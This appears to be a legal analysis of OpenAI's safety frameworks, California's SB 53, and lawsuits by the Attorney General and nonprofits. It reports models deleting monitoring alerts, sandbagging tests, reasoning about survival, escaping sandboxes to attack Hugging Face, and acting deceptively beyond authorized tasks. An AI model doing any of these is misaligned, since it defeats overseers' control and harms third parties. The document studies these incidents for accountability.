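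| | The safeguards column read alone | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards | It uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale | The same, and the model also has long-range autonomy |
| If OpenAI can't tell whether the model is autonomous | It needs the safeguards | It arguably doesn't need them yet |

OpenAI's best argument is based on the policy's procedure for choosing safeguards. Staff first identify the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm, then select protections against each one. The only misalignment harm in the cybersecurity row depends on autonomy, so if a model lacks autonomy, the safeguards arguably have nothing to prevent.

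The rest of the text mostly favors the critics. Where OpenAI limited a safeguard, it put the limit in the safeguards column, as with "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment". An appendix also lists five claims that OpenAI can use to meet the misalignment standard, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. That claim would have almost no use if only autonomous models needed the safeguards.

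Another table makes the requirement less clear. Its row on long-range autonomy lists, as a potential response, requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. This could mean every High model or only autonomous ones. The broader reading would have covered models that OpenAI already treated as High for biology, beginning with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. So OpenAI has a point that the drafting is poor, though its reading of the disputed sentence is the weaker one.

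Under the appendix, the two readings also differ less than they appear to. Even if the requirement had no autonomy condition, OpenAI could meet it by showing that the model lacked autonomy. The readings differ mainly in what happens when OpenAI doesn't know whether the model lacks autonomy.

### What OpenAI knew about autonomy

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Outside testing gave OpenAI some support. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multistage attacks in one of Irregular's benchmarks from start to finish and consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next.

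But OpenAI also conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. The appendix suggests using such evaluations to show that a model can't act on its own. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so it could try to show this another way, but a proxy test is weaker evidence than those evaluations would provide.

Some of OpenAI's own results supported the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off alarms, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by accident, and similar attempts failed after OpenAI fixed the mistake. Still, the framework's warning was about models that disable monitoring. The US government's Center for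 AI Standards and Innovation also observed the model making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work.

Another problem is that OpenAI's definitions overlap. A model can reach High cybersecurity capability by automating cyber operations from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that can do this is already close to the definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack without human direction as its example. The two aren't identical, because a short attack might not need a long series of actions and the autonomy definition also includes deceiving people where necessary. Still, it is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure about the first and fairly confident about the second.

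The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI broke its framework even as OpenAI itself interprets it. OpenAI had sensibly treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, and he thinks it had to do the same for autonomy. That would be more cautious, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't clearly require it. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Under its own interpretation, OpenAI would therefore have a fair defense if its experts honestly weighed the evidence and concluded that the model wasn't autonomous. That conclusion would need much better support if safeguards were required by default.

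### A clarification in place of an amendment

OpenAI put its explanation in the system card and promised to make the meaning more explicit in later versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project also thought OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion beforehand.

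Under SB 53, it matters whether the note clarified OpenAI's framework or amended it. If the note only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to amend. If it added a new condition, it was probably a material modification, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify. A paragraph in a report on one model does not count as publishing a modified framework, though OpenAI did at least disclose its position on the day of the release.

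The disclosure may also have come too late for some of the conduct, because the disputed safeguards concern use inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's developers saying that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. If that use was large enough and happened after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI could have broken the rule before releasing the model. A note on February 5 could explain the earlier rule but couldn't change it retroactively.

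### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's frontier AI framework in February. OpenAI published the separate document it now uses for SB 53 only on May 28. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not dispute that the law covered the framework. If OpenAI later argued that the law did not cover the Preparedness Framework, it would have to point to another framework it had published by January, or face a claim that it had published none.

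The Attorney General would next have to prove that the sentence was a requirement. OpenAI could point out that the column's heading calls its contents "guidelines". The Attorney General would answer that the entry begins with "Require", and that OpenAI promises elsewhere in the document not to deploy High models until it has sufficiently minimized the risks.

OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" and considered them a necessary precaution, so it would be a poor defense to say that it had determined only that the model might be High. Whether OpenAI used the model internally on a "large scale" is harder to establish from public documents. The company doesn't define the phrase, so the Attorney General would need records of how many employees used the model, and for what.

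Finally, the Attorney General would have to prove that adequate safeguards were missing. The best evidence is OpenAI's admission that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions afterward, did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". OpenAI could respond that good behavior by the model is another way to meet the standard. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of covert deception, as in earlier models. But it found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

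The Attorney General wouldn't have to prove that the model hurt anyone. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't help OpenAI much, because it doesn't excuse a failure to comply. But the exception could protect OpenAI's public claim of compliance if a court found that the wording was open to both readings. A charge that OpenAI had misled the public would therefore be harder to win than the charge that it broke the framework.

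### Who should bear the cost of the ambiguity

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A framework isn't a contract, but the same reasoning applies fairly well. OpenAI wrote the framework, could have put the autonomy condition in the safeguards column, and had nearly ten months after publishing it to notice the problem before releasing the model. SB 53 would also be much less useful if a company could defend itself by citing an intention that no reader could have known about.

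OpenAI could answer that courts are reluctant to impose penalties under a rule that doesn't give fair warning. That argument is weaker when the defendant wrote the rule, but it might still persuade a judge to set a low penalty.

OpenAI's internal records would probably matter a lot. If drafts from April 2025 show that staff always meant to limit the safeguards to autonomous models, the company's account becomes believable, although a court might still hold it to the published text. If staff treated the safeguards as mandatory until following them threatened to delay GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's phrase "recently realized" would look like an excuse.

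Mowshowitz points out that such a case would, awkwardly, punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not having met it. Much of the evidence above comes from OpenAI's system card, and a company with a vaguer framework and a shorter report would be harder to bring a case against. He also thinks that avoiding a fine in the millions wouldn't be worth delaying a release by even a day. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, is harsher. Because SB 53 demands so little, letting a company choose its own plan and change it, he considers breaking that plan "especially embarrassing".

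### The framework that replaced it

OpenAI's framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework since May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's new framework omits the disputed sentence. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, the Attorney General would have no specific requirement for misalignment safeguards to enforce.

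The new framework also omits OpenAI's clearest pause condition, the Preparedness Framework's halt to development at the "Critical" level. Its third tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but does not require a halt. OpenAI keeps only a general rule that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and a statement that it may approve a model for continued development if those risks are acceptable. The Attorney General could argue that this statement implies a halt when the risks are unacceptable, but it is a much less direct promise.

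Critics invoked the halt in July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), several experts argued that the models that hacked Hugging Face had reached the Critical level. Johnston thought so too, but acknowledged that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones used in the hack might not qualify. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. By then the dispute was mainly about a voluntary promise, because the explicit halt was no longer in the document OpenAI had named for SB 53.

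### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

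The new framework could explain the decision. If OpenAI had found the model's remaining risks unacceptable, its framework would have prohibited deployment, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI to follow it. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and its loss-of-control tiers mostly measure what a model can do. The tiers include no published score for honesty or obedience that GPT-6.1 Astra could have failed to meet.

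The reported problems fit the Preparedness Framework better. To meet its misalignment standard, OpenAI can claim, among other things, that a model shows minimal signs of deception and that it reliably follows instructions. The test results would have weakened both claims. The chief executive still has the final say under the framework, so even this explanation leaves a lot to management's judgment.

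OpenAI had voluntarily stopped work before. In July it paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

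Management's judgment, informed by the company's tests, is therefore the most likely explanation, and SB 53 was probably a contributing factor at most. The public evidence can't settle this, because it doesn't include the standard that the model failed or show whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. It also doesn't show whether anyone inside the company wanted to release the model anyway, or whether its lawyers warned that doing so would break California law.

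Shelving the release was also a narrower step than pausing development. A company can still use a shelved model internally, and internal use was the conduct at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI evidently kept working on new models, since it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

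## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the models that escaped its test environment in July, not over GPT-5.3-Codex. He brought the case, *People v. OpenAI Foundation*, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions.

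One of Bonta's accusations, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", closely resembles an SB 53 violation, although the complaint's title does not name SB 53. If he can win on that accusation under older laws, a company's safety promises could have legal consequences in California even when they are outside its SB 53 framework, as Anthropic's delay commitments appear to be.

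### The July incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) running on those models reached the public internet. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a summary of the complaint, about 1,200 agents used a message board. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

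Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Nothing in this account comes close to meeting SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophic risk.

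Bonta's main concern is how OpenAI ran its tests. He objects that the company removes safeguards from models during experiments. Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, but removing safeguards makes containment and monitoring much more important. Bonta alleges that both were inadequate. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

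He also alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks. The targets included databases of widely used code and foreign governments' health databases. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The partial disclosure could still help Bonta under the UCL if OpenAI led the public to believe that it had disclosed every incident.

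### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. On September 30 he served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that he can make before filing a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's Office also said it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

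OpenAI had announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most capable models. According to Headwaters Wire's summary, the pause ended on October 1, the day after Bonta served the subpoena. It lasted about six days, while Anthropic's pause over the summer lasted several weeks.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena. He says the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of.

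The lawsuit came only 47 days after the subpoena. Companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers and hand over documents in batches, so an incomplete response after seven weeks doesn't prove obstruction. But OpenAI had already counted more than 80 incidents, so it could presumably have listed them.

The lawsuit gives Bonta stronger ways to get this information. In pretrial discovery, he can demand documents, question employees under oath and ask a judge to compel answers. Those records could also show how closely OpenAI followed its safety policies, which outsiders mostly can't see.

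### Misleading the public

A business practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the company intended to. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He considers these assurances misleading because OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

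OpenAI could argue that it was describing its aims, or that a general claim to take security seriously is too vague to deceive anyone. These defenses would be weaker for a specific promise. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had been incomplete, which gives the accusation some support.

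SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for this accusation because, by July, OpenAI's framework under that law was the Frontier Governance Framework. The company could have argued that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary. That argument would help OpenAI much less under the UCL, because a company can also mislead the public about a voluntary policy.

The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's RSP. If Anthropic told the public that it was honoring its delay commitments while secretly ignoring them, the Attorney General could sue over that statement even though the policy is voluntary. But this theory would probably not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause promise in February 2026, because Anthropic announced the change, and openly changing a policy doesn't mislead anyone about what the policy now is.

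SB 53 could still enter a UCL case indirectly. An "unlawful" practice under the UCL is one that breaks another law, so a prosecutor who proved an SB 53 violation could argue that it also violated the UCL. Bonta has not presented his case that way. He doesn't cite SB 53 in his opening allegations, and neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions it in describing his claims.

### A danger to the public

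For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. The claim doesn't depend on any promise. He argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The California Attorney General's Office objected in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

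One difficulty is that the July attack mainly affected one company, which could sue for its own losses. Bonta has a better argument if he relies on the whole series of incidents and the risk of more. Even then, a judge may hesitate to apply a doctrine best known for polluted water and blocked roads to the way a company conducts research.

OpenAI may also argue that the danger has passed. It has described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that Bonta's answer relies partly on OpenAI's later disclosures. In October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. In November, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more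 capable.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had, since July, published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoena.

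Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic stopped some training after its own model took unauthorized actions during a test. That might persuade a judge that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, but it wouldn't excuse a misleading statement by the company. The Anthropic incident could also encourage Bonta to investigate OpenAI's competitors.

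On November 22, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Even if OpenAI received the complaint on the day Bonta filed it, its response would not be due until December 16. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether the alleged conduct would violate either law.

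### Why Bonta may have avoided SB 53

In his published remarks about the lawsuit, Bonta discusses OpenAI's conduct but doesn't explain his choice of laws, so his reasons have to be inferred. The most likely reason is the remedies available. Boone describes the lawsuit as an effort to force OpenAI to change its business practices, and SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

| | SB 53 | UCL | Public nuisance |
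|---|---|---|---|
| What the Attorney General must prove | The company broke one of the act's duties, such as complying with its framework | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | The company substantially and unreasonably interfered with a public right |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Court orders | None in the penalty section | Orders to stop the practice and return money | Orders to end the nuisance |

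Bonta has asked for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. The orders could require better isolation or monitoring without stopping OpenAI's research. It is less clear whether a court could order the research to halt. Bonta also wants restitution, meaning the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be difficult to calculate because OpenAI was still experimenting with these models and wasn't selling them.

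Bonta may also have considered how hard an SB 53 violation would be to prove. He would have had to identify a requirement in the right framework and show that OpenAI broke it, and he would have faced arguments about whether the requirement concerned catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The UCL requires no minimum level of harm and has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception.

Bonta may not have had enough evidence for an SB 53 claim in November. The best evidence of whether OpenAI followed its framework is in the company's internal records, and he alleges that OpenAI withheld many of them. He could ask to add the claim later if discovery produces that evidence.

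Older laws are also more predictable, because courts have interpreted the UCL for decades, while none has decided what it means to "comply with" a frontier AI framework. For example, the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* that a judge, not a jury, decides a UCL case in which the government seeks penalties and an injunction. But if Bonta wins without relying on SB 53, companies will still not know how closely that law requires them to follow their frameworks.

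### How a court would count UCL violations

A UCL penalty of $2,500 is far smaller than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but a court may find far more violations under the UCL. Bonta has asked for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. If both were liable for every violation, the maximum would be $5,000 per violation, and 200 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

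The UCL doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts them. The figures below assume both defendants are liable and pay the maximum. The last row uses an invented number of customers.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole course of conduct | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
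| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading assurance | 1 million | $5 billion |

A court would more plausibly count the tests that OpenAI ran without adequate safeguards, or the people it misled, than count agents or their actions. Counting agents or actions would be a strange way to measure OpenAI's business practices, because the company decided how to run its tests but didn't separately decide on each of the 17,600 actions.

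The California Supreme Court used the second method in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, counting violations by the number of people who heard the sales pitch, not by the number of false statements in it. Courts have since used other methods when those fit the facts better. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of the UCL and a related false advertising law and imposed $1,250 for each, or about $344 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's sales representatives said in conversation.

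The Johnson & Johnson case shows how small penalties can add up, but Bonta would have to prove the number of violations. Johnson & Johnson had distributed brochures and other marketing materials that a court could count. OpenAI published many of its assurances in policy documents and blog posts, and Bonta may struggle to establish how many people read them. Even if the number of violations is clear, the judge must also consider factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct, whether it was willful and the defendant's assets, so the maximum penalty is far from certain.

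The UCL and SB 53 create different incentives for a company that wants to keep a promise vague. Advertising a safety promise widely could make breaking it much more expensive under the UCL, but SB 53's maximum penalty for breaking a framework doesn't depend on how many people knew about the promise.

### The promises in OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta already had another way to influence OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015, and attorneys general have special powers over nonprofits, as the Associated Press noted in *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). When OpenAI wanted to adopt a more conventional for-profit structure, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed its financial and governance plans, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

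Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments. One commitment was an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Under the terms Delaware announced in October 2025, this committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

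An agreement of this kind avoids one of SB 53's main weaknesses, which is that OpenAI can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. One party to a binding agreement normally can't change it alone. If OpenAI abolished the committee or released a model without the required review, Bonta could try to enforce the agreement without having to prove that the company had misled anyone.

The committee's power to halt a release is not a pause condition, because the committee may decide not to use it. If it reviews a dangerous model and approves it, OpenAI has probably complied with the agreement. A power over releases would also have done little about the July incident, which happened during testing. The complaint's title doesn't list breach of the 2025 agreement as a claim, though Bonta could still use OpenAI's commitments as evidence of what the company knew it should be doing.

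Anthropic has no known equivalent. It has always been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose, so it never needed an attorney general's approval to convert from a nonprofit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has some similar functions, but Anthropic made no promise to the state when it created the trust.

Delaware law lets larger shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose, but this doesn't turn the delay commitments in the RSP into duties. A board could use Anthropic's existing argument about less careful competitors to defend a decision to keep training.

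California could obtain enforceable commitments from Anthropic by suing it and settling. The parties to a lawsuit can agree on terms and ask a judge to enter them as a judgment, which makes a breach punishable as contempt of court. Bonta's case against OpenAI could end this way. If the terms required OpenAI to stop testing whenever its monitoring failed, and to resume only after an outside expert approved the repairs, OpenAI would have a pause condition that it couldn't remove by publishing a new policy.

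## The nonprofits' lawsuit and whether a court could order a halt

On November 12, 2026, four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the UCL. They asked a different San Francisco judge for a much broader order than Bonta sought. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the filing date, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

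No company has promised anything like the halt the nonprofits want, so they can't win by asking a court to enforce the defendants' frameworks. A court might more readily order a company to keep a promise that is in its SB 53 framework, although SB 53 itself doesn't provide for such an order.

### What the nonprofits allege

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

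- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of

Some of the nonprofits' evidence concerns past harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes agents that entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest concerns possible future harm, and much of it comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.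 That warning could help the nonprofits because courts traditionally grant injunctions when money would not be an adequate remedy.

A practice is unlawful under the UCL only if it breaks another law, and the nonprofits appear to rely mainly on public nuisance law. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports their claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. This claim closely follows California's definition of a nuisance. The nonprofits also call the practices unfair, a separate ground that doesn't require breaking another law.

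None of the five practices is a failure to follow a framework, and neither Swenson nor Reuters mentions SB 53 in describing the suit. This makes sense as a strategy, because a claim based on frameworks could stop each company only from doing what it had promised not to do, and the nonprofits want to stop all five. Such a claim would also draw attention to a law that lets companies keep building frontier models as long as they publish and follow their own rules.

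Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and the usual 30-day period would not end before mid-December.

Several states have asked for narrower limits on OpenAI. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.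 All nine states at least propose conditions under which work could continue, though it would be very hard to test whether a model is "aligned with human values."

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because less careful competitors might continue. Unlike one company's voluntary pause, the order the nonprofits want would stop five leading developers together. It would also carry less legal risk than a coordinated voluntary pause. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit face a separate lawsuit accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company that slows down because a judge ordered it to has a much better answer to that accusation. But the order wouldn't bind Chinese developers or American ones that the nonprofits haven't sued.

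The allegations may be more persuasive than the request for a halt. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) argues that the 63-page complaint contains substantial evidence of control problems but tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict the behavior of aircraft or drugs with complete certainty either, and society manages those risks without banning the products. The comparison is imperfect because regulators approve aircraft and drugs before companies can sell them, and no agency does this for frontier models. But that difference mainly supports creating such an agency, which a judge can't do.

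### Why SB 53 leads only to a penalty

Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), SB 53's penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". The section doesn't mention injunctions. The omission looks deliberate, because another part of the act lets employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction.

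SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have given the Attorney General much broader remedies than SB 53 does. The National Law Review lists injunctions, compensatory and punitive damages, and attorneys' fees among them, in addition to penalties based on computing costs. Those penalties were for violations that caused death, bodily harm or significant property damage, so an injunction might have been the Attorney General's main remedy if a developer had broken its safety protocol without causing such harm. SB 53 allows a penalty for a harmless breach but doesn't provide for an order to end it.

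SB 1047 would also have made it easier to stop a training run. The bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to write its protocol and be able to shut the model down fully before training began. A judge could have prohibited a developer from starting without both. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected outsiders to read the published protocols, point out failures and apply public pressure, with an injunction available if the situation was dire enough. SB 53 kept the published documents but left out the injunction.

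Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. A developer could argue that legislators had seen a bill with injunctions vetoed and knowingly wrote one without them. The history supports that argument fairly well for SB 53's own remedies. It gives weaker support to the claim that nobody can get an injunction under another law, because SB 53 preserves remedies that exist elsewhere.

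A judge would probably refuse an injunction based on SB 53 alone. Section 3369 of California's Civil Code bars injunctions to enforce a penalty or a criminal law, except in a case of nuisance or where another law allows it. This keeps judges from replacing the punishment legislators chose with one of their own. SB 53 enforces the duty to follow a framework only through a penalty.

Section 17202 of the UCL makes an exception for unfair competition cases, allowing injunctions "notwithstanding Section 3369", even to enforce a penalty. Anyone who wants a court to order compliance with a framework therefore has a strong reason to sue under the UCL.

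### Borrowing a violation of SB 53

The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999) that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and treats them as unlawful practices that a plaintiff can challenge separately. For a framework, the argument would have four steps:

1. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework.
2. The developer broke a requirement in its framework, so it violated SB 53.
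3. It did so in the course of business, so the violation was an unlawful business practice.
4. The UCL allows a court to order the developer to stop that practice.

Lawyers already expect prosecutors to use this route for another California AI law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but has no enforcement provision. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) concludes that the Attorney General would probably enforce that law through the UCL. SB 53 is a harder case because it has an enforcement provision, which a developer could argue is the only remedy.

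That argument would probably fail against the Attorney General. Section 17205 of the UCL makes its remedies cumulative with those in other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and SB 53 doesn't. The Attorney General could therefore seek SB 53's penalty and a UCL injunction for the same breach.

Whether a private group could do the same depends on the word "only" in SB 53's penalty section. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes the restriction as applying to the civil penalty, which matches the statute's wording. A nonprofit seeking an injunction but no penalty would be requesting a remedy that the sentence containing "only" doesn't mention.

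The leading cases mostly support the nonprofit. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company use the UCL against a supermarket chain accused of selling cigarettes to minors, even though the company couldn't have directly enforced the criminal law against such sales. The court reached a similar result in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), which concerned a federal banking law after Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it.

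Developers' best precedent is an insurance case, *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013). The same court confirmed there that private plaintiffs can't use the UCL to enforce a state ban on unfair insurance practices, because it had earlier held that legislators did not intend the ban to allow private suits. But it let the policyholder sue over the same conduct on the separate ground of false advertising. A developer would have to persuade a judge that SB 53's restriction blocks UCL suits in the same way.

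California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly closes this route by providing that nothing in it shall "serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law". SB 53's penalty section has no such sentence, so its restriction to the Attorney General probably doesn't block a private UCL claim, although no court has decided the point.

Local prosecutors could try the same route. The California Supreme Court held in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020) that a district attorney can seek remedies for violations outside the county. San Francisco's district attorney might therefore sue a developer even if the Attorney General had decided not to.

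| Who sues | Remedy under SB 53's penalty section | Remedy under the UCL | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | Proving that the company broke a definite requirement |
| Local prosecutor | None | The same | Showing that SB 53 leaves room for local enforcement |
| Nonprofit | None | Injunction | Showing that the breach cost it money or property |

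### Lost money and diverted staff

Stop Youth Addiction could sue even though it had suffered no injury itself. California voters ended such suits in 2004 with Proposition 64, which limits private UCL cases to people and organizations that have lost money or property "as a result of" the unfair competition. Prosecutors don't have to meet this requirement.

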